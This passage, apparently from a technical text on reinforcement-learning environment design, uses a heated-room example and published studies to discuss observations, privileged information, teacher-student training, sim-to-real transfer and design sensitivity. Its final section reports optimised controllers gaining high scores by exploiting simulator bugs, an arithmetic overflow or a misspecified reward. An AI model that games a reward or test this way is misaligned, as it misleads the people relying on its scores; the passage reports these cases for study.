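Suppose the occupants of the heated room set the thermostat to 20 °C half the time and 16 °C the other half, unpredictably, and the policy observes only the room temperature. The reward falls by $w$ euros per hour for each degree below the current target, without discounting. Between 16 and 20 °C, each extra degree costs €0.02 an hour to heat and saves an average of $w/2$ in penalties. If $w$ is €0.03, the average saving is only €0.015, so the best policy holds 16 °C all the time, although a policy that could read the thermostat would hold 20 °C whenever people asked for it. If $w$ is €0.05, the best policy holds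 20 °C all the time, which wastes €0.08 an hour when the target is 16 °C.

The fix is to include the target in the observations. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (Pinto et al., 2017) gives its policies the goal as an input, and walking robots usually receive the commanded speed. A record of past temperatures could not replace the thermostat setting as an input, because the setting affects the room only through the policy.

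Occupancy is different because a policy can sometimes infer it from other measurements. If the reward counts discomfort only while somebody is at home, a policy without an occupancy sensor makes the same kind of compromise. But each person adds roughly 0.1 kW of heat to the room. With four people present, the next temperature is 0.05 °C higher than the update equation predicts, and after an hour the difference is almost 0.2 °C. A policy can't detect this from one reading, but it can from a short history of temperatures and heating commands if the thermometer is precise enough. That history still doesn't show when people are about to arrive, so a policy that should preheat the room also needs a clock or a calendar.

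With a delayed actuator, the missing information is what the controller itself has already ordered. Suppose a heating command takes two steps, or half an hour, to reach the room, and an open window has cooled the room to 19.75 °C. The right command depends on how much heat is already on its way, which the thermometer doesn't show. A rule that would be ideal without the delay orders whatever heat brings the room to 20 °C in one step:

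$$Q_t = \frac{20 - 0.975\,T_t}{0.125}$$

At 19.75 °C this comes to 5.95 kW. The temperature hardly changes over the next two steps, so the rule outputs almost as much power at each. The room overshoots to 20.5 °C, falls to 19.1 °C and keeps swinging, even with the heat pump limited to 6 kW.

If the observation includes the two pending commands, the policy can predict the room's temperature when the new command takes effect and use that temperature in the rule instead. The room then reaches 20 °C on the third step and stays there. The simulator also has to include the delay, or training won't reward the policy for using the pending commands.

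### Readings that are present but wrong

Now suppose the thermometer reads 0.5 K too high. A policy that holds the reading at 20 °C keeps the room at 19.5 °C. The heat pump delivers 3.9 kW instead of 4, so the electricity bill falls from 40 to 39 cents an hour. The log shows no comfort violation, because it contains readings from the same faulty thermometer. An engineer who compares the log with the simulation would conclude that the controller is doing slightly better than expected. With a comfort weight of €0.10 per degree-hour, the colder room adds a penalty of 5 cents an hour, so the true score is 4 cents an hour worse.

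A longer history doesn't expose the fault. The faulty reading $\hat T$ follows

$$\hat T_{t+1} = 0.975\,\hat T_t + 0.125\,(Q_t + 0.1)$$

which is exactly how a correct reading would behave with an extra 0.1 kW of heat in the room. A policy that infers occupancy from its history would respond as if one more person were always at home. It takes an independent measurement, such as a second thermometer, to tell the two apart.

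Software can also corrupt a correct reading by rescaling it incorrectly. Neural networks train more easily if their inputs have similar sizes, but a building's sensors might report power in thousands of watts and a valve opening between 0 and 1. Engineers therefore rescale each observation, often by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Pinto and colleagues use running values of both. The values at the end of training become part of the policy, so the real controller has to use the same ones.

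Suppose the room averaged 18 °C in training, with a standard deviation of 2 °C. A reading of 20 °C becomes +1, and the policy learns to keep its input at +1. If the deployment software calculates new statistics from the real house, where the temperature has averaged 20 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, then +1 means 20.5 °C. If the software keeps updating these statistics, the average rises as the room warms, and the effective target rises with it. A mistake in units causes a larger error. For example, if a sensor sends 68 °F and the software treats the number as Celsius, the training statistics convert it to +25, far hotter than anything in training. An engineer can catch these errors by running the same recorded sensor data through the training code and the deployment code and checking that both produce the same action.

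### Which observations help?

The simplest option is to let the controller observe every available signal. Kim and Ha (2020) tested this option in *Observation Space Matters* on four standard simulated tasks: balancing a double pendulum, and moving a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". They changed only the observations, kept the rewards, actions and learning algorithm fixed, and repeated each training run with ten random seeds.

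All the observation sets worked reasonably well for the pendulum. On the three locomotion tasks, raw sensor readings (joint angles and speeds, plus the body's orientation, rotation and acceleration) gave the slowest learning on average. Adding the body's height and linear velocity helped noticeably. Adding signals for whether each foot touches the ground made little difference, although many engineers consider them essential for walking. Including a history of two steps helped slightly, mostly with the raw sensors.

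When Kim and Ha added horizontal position to the hopper's observations, learning slowed sharply. Adding the time, a frame counter and even random numbers had no noticeable effect. Kim and Ha suspect that a signal is harmful if it dominates the early stages of learning but is irrelevant over longer time horizons.

To find such signals automatically, they trained a policy while randomly blanking 10% of its inputs, so that it wouldn't depend too heavily on any single one. They then replaced one input at a time with random values from its normal range. Randomising the hopper's forward velocity cut its score from 1,051 to 529, so the policy was using it. Randomising the horizontal position raised the score to 1,451, which suggested that this signal was harmful. The test depends on the blanking rate. At 1%, the policy scored 2,685, but randomising the position lowered the score to 983, which made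 the harmful signal look essential.

Kim and Ha built this test into a search that starts with the raw sensors. The search adds a group of signals, trains briefly and keeps the group if the score improves. It then removes signals that fail the test. The table shows how many of ten searches kept each group.

| Added signals | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity of the body | 9 | 10 | 7 |
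| Positions of the body parts | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Previous action | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Foot contact | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The search matched or beat the standard observations in learning speed except on the half-cheetah, where a smaller set worked better and the search tended to keep redundant signals. The experiment measured learning in simulation, not transfer. Its clearest result was that the body's linear velocity was the most useful addition, but this velocity is hard to measure on real robots. *Keeping Jerk in Check* (2026), which trains a walking robot, withholds it from the final policy for that reason.

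### Information that exists only in the simulator

Privileged information is information that is available in simulation but not on the real system. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists exact velocities, contact forces, object positions and terrain geometry among its examples. Exact friction and a perfect weather forecast also qualify. A policy that depends on any of these can't run on the real system without a substitute, which will be less accurate than the signal the policy learned to rely on.

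Suppose the outdoor temperature will drop to −15 °C for two hours. The heat pump, at its maximum of 6 kW, can't hold the room at 20 °C in that cold, so the policy has to preheat the room. With a perfect forecast, it preheats to 21.1 °C, and the room ends the two hours at 20 °C. If the outdoor temperature is instead −17 °C, the same plan leaves the room at 19.6 °C. A policy trained on forecasts with realistic errors would have learned to leave a margin.

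Privileged information is already available in the simulator, so ignoring it altogether would be wasteful. There are two standard ways to use it in training without giving it to the finished controller.

### A critic with more information than the policy

Many algorithms train two neural networks together. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the return that will follow from a given state, and the algorithm uses its estimates $V$ to judge each action:

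$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\,V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The algorithm makes an action more likely if $\delta_t$ is positive, meaning the action turned out better than expected, and less likely if $\delta_t$ is negative. It also uses $\delta_t$ to correct the critic. The controller needs the critic only during training, so the critic can use the simulator's full state while the actor receives only what real sensors will supply. This arrangement is called an asymmetric actor-critic.

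Suppose people come home to the heated room while it is cold. A critic without an occupancy signal predicts an average reward, so it scores every action as worse than expected for as long as they are there. If the critic has the signal, its prediction drops once when they arrive, and it then compares each action with what is achievable in a cold, occupied room. This gives the actor a much less noisy training signal, although the actor still can't observe whether anyone is home.

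Pinto and colleagues used this method to train a robot to act from camera images, while the critic received the exact state of the scene. In simulated tasks, the critic's extra information significantly improved performance. On a real robot, the policies picked up, pushed and moved a block without training on real-world data.

Those tasks may have been unusually favourable. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, point out that each camera image showed almost the whole workspace, so the actor was missing very little. If important things are hidden, a critic that uses only the state can mislead the actor. A policy with a memory may act differently in the same state, depending on what it observed earlier, and so earn different returns. A critic without that history can only average those returns. Baisero and Amato therefore give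 the critic both the history and the state.

Later theory supports the basic idea. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) shows that, for linear critics, access to the state removes the errors caused by confusing one state with another. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) prove that the critic can replace the full state with any signal that depends on it, without biasing the updates. In their experiments, well-chosen signals could match or outperform the full state.

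### A teacher and a student

The other method trains two policies. Shi's lecture *Sim2Real Robot Learning* describes training a teacher in simulation with privileged information, training a student to imitate it using only the information available on the real robot, and then deploying the student.

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed a well-known version, Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*), for a 12-kilogram four-legged robot. Their simulator uses 17 numbers to describe the robot's load, the strength of its 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground. In the first phase, an encoder compresses these into 8 numbers, and the policy learns to walk using those 8 numbers, its sensor readings and its previous action. Because the encoder and policy train together, the 8 numbers come to represent whatever matters for choosing actions.

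The real robot can't measure the 17 numbers, so in the second phase Kumar and colleagues train an adaptation module to estimate the 8 compressed numbers from the last half-second of sensor readings and actions. This is possible because a heavy load or a slippery floor changes how the legs respond to a command. The correct values are known in simulation, so the module can be trained by supervised learning. During this phase the policy walks using the module's estimates, which are poor at first, so that the training data includes the stumbles those errors cause and not only smooth walking. On the robot, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second and the policy acts 100 times a second.

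Kumar and colleagues compared several methods in simulation, with conditions that changed during each run and sometimes went beyond the training range.

| Method | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Policy with the true 8 numbers | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| One policy trained to cope with all conditions | 62.4% |
| Estimating the 17 physical numbers directly | 56.5% |
| RMA without its adaptation module | 52.1% |

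RMA lost less than 3 percentage points by estimating the hidden information instead of receiving it. Estimating the physical quantities themselves worked much worse. Different combinations of these quantities can have the same effect on the robot. Such combinations can't be told apart from the sensor history, and the policy doesn't need to distinguish them.

The real robot walked over sand and mud without a failure and carried up to 12 kilograms, its own weight, with a high success rate. Without the module, it stopped moving forward with loads above 8 kilograms. It also managed stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of attempts, though its training included no stairs. It had no camera, so it could react to a step only after touching it.

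### What a student cannot copy

Imitation works only if the student's observations contain some information about the inputs the teacher relies on. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) gives the example of a goal whose location only the teacher receives. The teacher heads straight for the goal, but no student can learn to do the same, however long it trains.

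When nearly identical observations call for different actions, a student trained to minimise its average error will also choose something in between, which may suit neither case. *BRACE* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot, notes that pushing on something and resisting an outside force need different joint actions even though the sensor readings are nearly identical. *BRACE* avoids this problem by using a network that can represent several distinct actions and by giving the student the intended task as an input.

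Sometimes the teacher's behaviour lacks a step that the student needs. In *RAIL* (2026), for example, a teacher observes every neighbouring cell of a grid, so it never has to turn round. A student with a narrower view would have to turn and look first, which the teacher never demonstrates. *RAIL* prevents this by training the teacher using only information that the student can also observe. The restricted teacher is probably weaker, but the student can imitate it. Engineers can also continue training the student on the task reward, or add a sensor.

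*SOLO* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on recovering the teacher's information accurately. The teacher controls a humanoid robot using a perfect map of ground heights and the robot's true velocity. The student has only a depth camera on the robot's chest and a record of the robot's own movements. It estimates the map and velocity with a separate network and chooses its actions from those estimates. On the hardest simulated terrain, SOLO's map network had an average height error of 2.3 centimetres, compared with 7.6 and 9.3 for two earlier designs. Students using SOLO's network crossed stepping stones in 96% of attempts, compared with 3% and 0% for those using the earlier designs.

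Usually the student learns to match the teacher's action in each situation separately. Sun and colleagues also changed this, by adding a penalty to the reward when the student disagrees with the teacher in the next situation. The penalty discourages actions that lead to situations the student can't handle. With no further training, the real robot succeeded in 69 of 70 trials on seven kinds of terrain and completed a 1.5-kilometre outdoor route without a fall or a reset.

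In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) train the teacher and student at the same time, then adapt the student using about half an hour of data from the real robot. They tested a 19-kilogram two-legged robot with a 15-kilogram load. In simulation, their method succeeded in 97% of test segments and RMA in 70%, even though RMA's training had included loads that heavy. On hardware, the adapted policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on an oiled surface, while the unadapted policy failed every time. They didn't run RMA on the hardware, and RMA needs no data from the new conditions, so the comparison isn't entirely even.

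| Robot | Available to the final policy | Available only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Joint angles and speeds, body tilt, foot contact, past actions | Load, motor strength, friction, ground height |
| Sun and colleagues | Depth camera, joint and body movement, past actions, commanded velocity | Exact ground map, true velocity |
| Dai and colleagues | Joint and body movement, past actions, commanded velocity and gait | True velocity, joint torques, foot forces, added mass, body height |

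### Simulators that leave out part of the state

Privileged information is something the simulator has and the robot lacks. The simulator can also leave out part of the real system's state. For example, the simulated heated room has no separate wall temperature.

Deng, Li and Hanna (2026), in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*, study this problem with NAO, a small humanoid robot. Their simulator treats the robot as a point with a position and velocity, although the real robot's state takes 30 numbers, including its joint angles. A robot standing firmly and one about to topple after a sharp turn can look identical in the simulator, but they need different actions.

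An incomplete state also limits how far real data can correct the simulator. The usual approach is to learn a correction from the current state and action. If the state leaves out something important, the same state and action can lead to different results, and the correction can only learn their average. Deng and colleagues show that both the correction and the policy therefore have to depend on the history.

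The ASTRA method starts with recordings from the real robot. For each recorded step, it places the simulated robot in the same position, applies the same action and compares the outcomes. A neural network with a memory learns to correct the difference. It also learns to predict the real reward and its own next internal summary of the history, so that the summary retains what matters for the task. The policy then trains in the corrected simulator with this summary as its observation, and a second network produces a matching summary on the real robot.

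| Method | Walking through a maze | Kicking a ball into a goal |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27% | 7% |
| RMA | 51% | 10% |
| Training with randomly varied physics | 50% | 40% |
| Correction with history, but without the extra predictions | 53% | 37% |
| ASTRA | 73% | 56% |

These are success rates on the real robot, averaged over three training runs with 20 trials each. In the maze, ASTRA's successful routes were longer than the uncorrected policy's (12.3 metres compared with 10.9) because it took corners less tightly. RMA's poor result at kicking fits its design, since it estimates known physical quantities such as friction and can't adjust for mechanisms missing from the simulator.

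ASTRA needed 50 recorded runs for the maze and 200 for kicking. It also requires engineers to know how each real state corresponds to a simulated one, which is easy for a position on the floor but much harder for raw camera images. Deng and colleagues expect the method to fail if the simulator leaves out too much, but they have no rule yet for how much it can omit. In their simulated humanoid tests, every method became more stable when the simulator modelled the full body instead of treating the torso and arms as one rigid piece.

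## How much do design choices and hidden settings change the result?

Changing a single line of the specification can change what a controller learns, as in the heated room example. To measure this effect in larger systems, researchers keep the physical task and the learning algorithm fixed, change one part of the simulated environment and train again. They repeat each training run with different random seeds because two runs of the same design can give very different results.

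### Two power grids

Wolgast and Nieße made such a comparison in *Learning the Optimal Power Flow*. The task is to find the cheapest generator settings for a given demand while keeping voltages, line loads and exchanges with neighbouring grids within limits. Conventional solvers can do this, but they are slow when users need frequent solutions or have millions of scenarios to check, whereas a trained policy produces settings almost immediately.

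The experiments used two simulated power grids. One of the problems involves reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work but affects the voltage.

| | Voltage control | Economic dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 59 connection points, 111 loads | 372 connection points, 79 loads |
| The policy sets | Reactive power of 5 generators | Active power of 42 generators |
| Cost to minimise | Losses and payments for reactive power | Payments for active power |
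| Training steps | 1 million | 2 million |

Wolgast and Nieße started from a default design, changed one category at a time, and trained each version ten times. They tested the policies on 6,720 realistic grid states that none of them had trained on. They measured the share of answers that broke a limit and how far the cost of the valid answers was from the conventional solver's optimum.

The choice of training states had by far the largest effect. The default was a set of realistic demand and generation profiles. When the states were drawn uniformly at random within each unit's range, the voltage controller almost never found a valid answer. The conventional solver also failed on more than 99% of these states because the combinations of values were unrealistic, even though each value was within its normal range. Real loads seldom peak together, for example, but uniform draws put the 111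 loads, on average, halfway up their ranges at the same time. Draws from a bell curve around each unit's usual value worked much better. In voltage control, 1.57% of answers broke a limit after training on these states, compared with 1.19% after training on realistic ones.

Extra observations mattered much less. The default Markov design gives the policy only what it needs to determine the best action, mainly demand, generation and prices. The redundant design adds voltages and line loads, which the policy could in principle compute from the other observations. Adding them improved costs slightly but made violations slightly more common, although Wolgast and Nieße had expected fewer violations. Training also took about 30% longer because the simulator had to calculate the power flows twice.

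The default also gives the policy one attempt at each grid state. With five attempts, it can correct a violation after observing it, but it trains on a fifth as many different states and has to learn how each attempt affects the next. One attempt worked better on almost every measure. The exception was violations in economic dispatch, which fell from 1.24% with one attempt to 0.96% with five attempts and a discount factor of 0.9.

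The last comparison concerned how to combine the cost $J$ with the penalty $P$ for broken limits. One reward adds them up, and the other replaces the cost with the penalty whenever a limit is broken:

$$r_{\text{sum}} = -J - P, \qquad r_{\text{replace}} = \begin{cases} -J + k & \text{if every limit holds} \\ -P & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant $k$ is meant to make any valid answer score higher than any invalid one. In voltage control, with $k$ based on the average cost of random actions, the summed reward with a high penalty beat the replaced reward on both measures. In economic dispatch, both rewards kept violations to about 0.1%, but the replaced reward found much cheaper answers and varied less between runs. Basing $k$ on the worst cost instead gave the fewest violations in most runs, but also the highest costs. It also made training unstable. In two of the ten dispatch runs,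 26% and 69% of the answers broke a limit.

Wolgast and Nieße attribute the difference to how cost and violations are related. They applied 1,000 random actions to each grid and found a correlation of +0.78 between the two in voltage control, so cheaper actions there also tend to respect the limits. Both terms of the summed reward then push the policy in the same direction, and it learns about cost even from actions that break the limits. In economic dispatch the correlation was −0.42. Turning generators down saves money but leaves a shortfall that the rules don't allow the grid to cover with imports. With a summed reward, the policy trades one goal against the other, whereas a replaced reward makes it satisfy the limits first.

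The heated room resembles economic dispatch because a colder room costs less to heat. With a replaced reward, the controller would keep the room at 20 °C whatever the penalty weight, as long as $k$ exceeds the 10 cents per step that this costs. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two problems that also differ in size, since one has 5 actions and the other has 42.

### An automated search over designs

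Changing one category at a time can miss combinations that work well. In *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design*, Wolgast and Nieße therefore used an optimisation algorithm to choose 15 settings at once. For each of five power-flow problems, it proposed 100 designs, trained three policies on each for 40,000 steps, and used the results to propose better ones, for a total of 1,500 training runs. For every problem, the search found designs that matched or beat the one Wolgast and Nieße had recommended a year earlier.

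Only two to five of the 15 settings had a statistically significant effect across the five problems. Two of them helped fairly consistently. The first subtracts the cost the grid would have had before the policy acted, so that the reward mostly reflects what the policy can influence. The second scales each action to what is currently possible. If a wind turbine can deliver only half its rated power, commands of 60% and 80% of the rating have the same result, and the policy learns nothing from trying both. With scaling, the commands set the turbine to 60% and 80% of the available power.

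The search also changed two earlier recommendations. Adding random states to the realistic ones helped, and so did some redundant observations, especially line loads and voltages. The first result does not contradict the earlier failure of random states, because the 2024 experiments tested only all-realistic and all-random training sets. Wolgast and Nieße deliberately limited the realistic data during the search, which favours random states. But they later trained two of the resulting designs, each with about 35% realistic states, on the full data set for 500,000 steps. Both still outperformed the old design when trained with the original learning algorithm.

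The advantage was less reliable with a different algorithm. In economic dispatch with that algorithm, the new design almost eliminated violations but had the worst costs of the four combinations tested. The search had partly fitted the environment to one algorithm. Some settings may also have appeared significant by chance. Wolgast and Nieße tested 15 settings against four criteria at the usual 5% threshold, so about three of the 60 tests would appear significant even if no setting mattered.

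Whether a setting appears to matter also depends on which values researchers compare. Farsang and Szegletes (2021), in *Importance of Environment Design in Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the exact best policy for a simple robot that collects empty cans and receives a penalty if its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. When the battery is low, the best policy is to recharge if the penalty is above about 0.67 and to keep searching if it is smaller. An experiment comparing penalties of 1 and 2 would therefore find no effect on the robot's behaviour, while one comparing 0.5 and 1 would find that it switches from searching to recharging.

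### A second discount factor in an office simulator

The power-flow studies varied settings that the researchers had chosen, but an engineer who downloads a simulator also inherits settings that somebody else chose. In *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, Li and Zhang (2026) examined sbsim, a simulator calibrated to a two-storey office building in Mountain View, California. The policy controls the supply air and hot water temperatures every five minutes. The reward weights comfort at 0.2, energy cost at 0.4 and carbon emissions at 0.4.

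The learning algorithm used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a planning horizon of 100 steps, or 8.3 hours. But sbsim also sends a discount of 0.9 with every step, and the learning software multiplies the two:

$$\gamma_{\text{eff}} = 0.99 \times 0.9 = 0.891, \qquad \frac{1}{1-0.891} \approx 9.2 \text{ steps} \approx 46 \text{ minutes}$$

An engineer who checked only the algorithm's settings would not have noticed the shorter horizon.

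The comfort term sensibly ignores the temperature of unoccupied rooms, so the only reason to preheat an empty office is the comfort of people who arrive later. Comfort two hours ahead counts for 79% of its value with the intended discount but only 6% with the effective discount, so the policy would have little incentive to start heating early on a winter morning.

Li and Zhang tested the controllers on a mild summer day, with outdoor temperatures between 15 and 20 °C. None of the controllers in the table violated the comfort limits.

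| Controller | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| The building's fixed schedule | $41.27 |
| Trained policy, default setup | $37.18 |
| Trained policy, discount corrected | $37.41 |
| Trained policy, without examples from the schedule | $35.57 |
| Both temperatures always at their minimum | $35.51 |

Compared with the fixed schedule, the default policy saves 10%, but leaving both temperatures at their lowest allowed values saves 14% and requires no training. Sunshine and the heat stored in the building kept the rooms comfortable at these settings. Almost all of the remaining cost is for electricity that the equipment still uses because it can't be switched off.

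Correcting the discount didn't reduce the cost, because planning ahead doesn't help when the same action is best all day. When Li and Zhang also doubled the comfort weight, the longer horizon led the policy to preheat, and the cost rose to $38.49. With other changes to the reward and the observations, the cost stayed between $37.18 and $37.42.

Most of the $1.67 gap between the default policy and the minimum came from the training examples. The default setup starts training with 1,440 recorded steps from the fixed schedule, which heats the water to 77 °C during working hours, although 37 °C was enough. Training without these examples removed $1.61 of the gap. Li and Zhang think the examples biased the policy towards high temperatures, and that the algorithm made this worse by rewarding varied actions, which discourages a policy from always choosing the minimum.

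These results come from one simulated building in mild summer weather. In a cold winter, the minimum settings would leave people cold, and the horizon and the examples could have quite different effects. Li and Zhang also give a single cost for each setup, with no spread across repeated runs, so the 23-cent difference after correcting the discount may be noise. Their advice to report the cost of the minimum settings is useful for other benchmarks too, because it takes almost no effort to follow and can reveal that a benchmark leaves very little to learn.

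### Time limits mistaken for endings

A time limit can shorten the planning horizon in much the same way. Suppose the heated room is always at 20 °C, each episode lasts one day, or 96 steps, and the policy has no clock. If the algorithm treats midnight as the end of the task, then one step in 96 seems to have no future. The estimated value $V$ of a room at 20 °C settles where

$$V = r + \gamma\,\tfrac{95}{96}\,V$$

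With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the effective discount factor is 0.98 and the horizon falls from 25 hours to about 12. The estimated cost of future heating falls from €10 to €4.92, although the room and the price of electricity are the same.

Treating the time limit as a truncation avoids this error. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper this way in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Although its training episodes lasted only 200 steps, it learned to hop for at least a million, or about two hours. The standard method, which treats a time limit like a fall, did significantly worse on the hopper and on a two-legged walker.

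If the task really ends at a fixed time, the policy should observe how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues compare this case with an unlimited task, using a small grid with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in another. Each move subtracts 1 point, and an episode lasts three steps. A policy that observes the remaining time stays put when it can't reach a goal. A policy trained for the unlimited task always heads for the 50 points. The standard method produces a policy that heads for the nearest goal even when it can't get there in time, which is wrong for both tasks.

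A policy that observes the remaining time can also learn behaviour that makes sense only at the end of an episode. In 300-step episodes, the hopper learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained some distance but made it fall. This suits a task that ends at the time limit, but a robot that has to keep going would need the other method.

Time limits also affect how quickly a policy first finds a goal. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the limit substantially changed how often an untrained policy happened to reach its goal. It recommends treating the limit as an adjustable setting of the learning method rather than part of the task.

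Some episodes end because the system has left its permitted range. The controller in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) receives a penalty when this happens during training. The engineers switched these endings off for the evaluation because, on the real system, a fallback controller takes over until the temperature is back in range, and then the learned controller resumes. A policy whose training episodes always stopped at the limit may have little experience of what to do next.

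### Starting states and control frequency

The engineers of that energy system also couldn't choose its condition at the start of a real test. In a simulator, every episode can begin from nearly the same state, as it does in many standard robot tasks. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a two-legged walker from a nearly fixed pose, then tested it with its joints starting anywhere within a growing share of their range. The table gives average scores from ten training runs.

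| Starting range in the test | Trained from a nearly fixed pose | Trained on the same range as the test |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly fixed | 2,459 | 2,459 |
| 30% of joint range | 644 | 2,359 |
| 50% of joint range | 199 | 1,793 |
| Full joint range | 10 | 585 |

The policy trained from one pose became almost useless, even though neither the robot nor the physics had changed. Training on varied starts helped a lot, but it was slower and didn't fully compensate for the harder starting positions. Narrow training hardly reduced the performance of a simulated half-cheetah. Reda and colleagues attribute this to its stability, which soon brings it into a familiar position wherever it starts.

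They also varied how many simulation steps each action lasts, which sets the control frequency. One step worked best for the hopper and the walker, two for a four-legged "ant", and three or four for a humanoid, while the half-cheetah wasn't particularly sensitive to the number. It isn't clear that the frequency alone caused these differences, because the discount factor stayed at 0.99 per action, so longer actions also lengthened the planning horizon.

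The constant bonus these robots receive for not falling also made a large difference. The walker tended to fall forward with no bonus, walked with the usual bonus of 1 per step, and balanced in place with a bonus of 5.

### Design choices tested on real hardware

All of these comparisons measured performance in simulation. In *The Crucial Role of Problem Formulation in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Schäfer, Krau and colleagues (2025) studied a small laboratory helicopter, a beam that two motors tilt to a required angle, both in simulation and on the real device. Their improved design used random target angles and starting positions, rescaled observations and actions, a penalty on large actions and much longer episodes. They tested each change by adding it to the original design and by removing it from the improved one, because a change can help in one design and do nothing in another.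 The improved design made training in simulation faster and more reliable. They then used it to train a policy from scratch on the real device, so the experiment didn't test transfer from the simulator.

Krau, Mandlmaier and colleagues (2026) tested sim-to-real transfer in *Impact of Markov Decision Process Design on Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*. The task was to match a target colour by adding portions of three printer inks, as a stand-in for industrial processes that mix fluids precisely. A camera measured the mixture's red, green and blue values, each from 0 to 255. A real trial succeeded if all three values came within 7.5 of the target in at most five steps. They tested five policies on four colours, with four trials per colour.

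| Policy observes the target | Training episodes | Simulated mixing | Successes in 16 real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20 steps, tolerance 10 | Simple average of colours | 7 |
| No | 20 steps, tolerance 10 | Simple average of colours | 0 |
| Yes | 5 steps, tolerance 7.5 | Simple average of colours | 0 |
| Yes | 5 steps, tolerance 7.5 | Model of light absorption and scattering | 8 |
| Yes | 5 steps, tolerance 7.5 | Model based on the inks' light spectra | 5 |

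Hiding the target from the policy eliminated every success, but this failure was hard to predict from the simulated score. That policy averaged 6.99 points per episode in simulation, slightly more than the 6.81 of the policy that did best on the real inks. The two scores come from different training conditions, so they aren't strictly comparable. The score was probably high because 20 steps and a loose tolerance allow a policy to try one mixture after another until it happens to match the target, while five steps allow few such attempts.

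Stricter training episodes also eliminated every success when the simulator used simple colour averaging, but policies trained with equally strict episodes and more realistic mixing succeeded. Krau and colleagues conclude that strict episodes help only if the simulated mixing is accurate enough. However, they didn't test realistic mixing with looser episodes on the hardware, so strict episodes may not have helped at all.

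The differences among the three successful policies are too small to rank them. The highest-scoring one succeeded in all eight trials with two of the colours and in none with the other two, so its 50% success rate reflects those four colours more than colour mixing in general.

None of the three mixing models could produce any of the four target colours within the tolerance of 7.5. The smallest tolerance any of them could meet was 9, and for one colour even the best model needed 33. The simulator would therefore have predicted failure in all 80 real trials, but 20 of them succeeded.

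## How does training exploit errors in a simulator?

The ink simulator made its policies look worse than they were, and an engineer who trusted it would have given up on them too early. Errors that make a policy look better than it is do more damage, because training steers the policy towards them. Suppose the model of the heated room contains a mistyped entry in the heat pump's efficiency table. At partial power, both the real and simulated pumps deliver 3 units of heat per unit of electricity. At the full 6 kW of heat, the real one delivers 2.5 units and the simulated one delivers 4. Heat at full power then costs 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in the simulator instead of 12, so training produces a policy that alternates between full power and off, running about two-thirds of the time. In simulation, this policy keeps the room near 20 °C for about 30 cents an hour, compared with 40 cents for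 steady heating, but in the real house it costs about 48 cents.

If the mistyped entry had been too low, say 1.5, the policy would have avoided full power, which is the right choice anyway. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) finds the same asymmetry for safety limits, where a simulator's error reduces the safety margin only if the simulator predicts safer behavior than actually occurs.

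Simulator exploitation means scoring well through behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. The reward in this example is correct, since the engineer wants a warm room and a low bill. Reward misspecification is a different fault, because a policy that exploits it, such as by leaving the heating off to save money, would score just as well in the real house. An engineer can often tell the two apart by calculating the same reward from real measurements. If only the reward formula is wrong, the score stays high.

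A lower score in reality than in simulation doesn't prove exploitation, though. If the real walls lost more heat than the simulated ones, the heating bill would rise under every policy that holds 20 °C. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore calls a simulator exploitable if one policy beats another in simulation but loses to it in reality, as the full-power policy does against steady heating.

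### Creatures that gained energy from nothing

Researchers who use simulated evolution to design virtual creatures and control programs ran into this problem early. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results and classifies those that exploited software or hardware bugs as "unintended debugging".

Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks to swim. His simulator used Euler's method, the same kind of update as in the heated room example. Its errors were harmless for ordinary movement but accumulated when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, so that the errors gave them extra energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

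Another simulator, for soft robots, saved computing time by taking longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. During the long time steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them back out. The energy from these pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers had to increase the damping at ground contact, raise the minimum body size and change how the simulator chose the length of its time steps.

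In 1997 Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, scoring it higher for putting less force on the aircraft and pilot. An enormous braking force produced a number too large for the program to store, so the number wrapped round to zero and earned a perfect score. Feldt became suspicious because nearly perfect solutions to a hard problem appeared almost immediately.

The same collection includes creatures that Sims rewarded for speed over the ground. They grew tall and fell over instead of walking. This was reward misspecification rather than a simulator error, because a real body of that shape would fall just as fast.

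Lehman and colleagues chose these accounts because they were surprising, so we can't infer from them how common exploitation is. The exploits are also easy to notice. Anyone watching a vibrating robot can see that something is wrong, but a heat pump that alternates between full power and off looks normal.

### Robots that slid along walls

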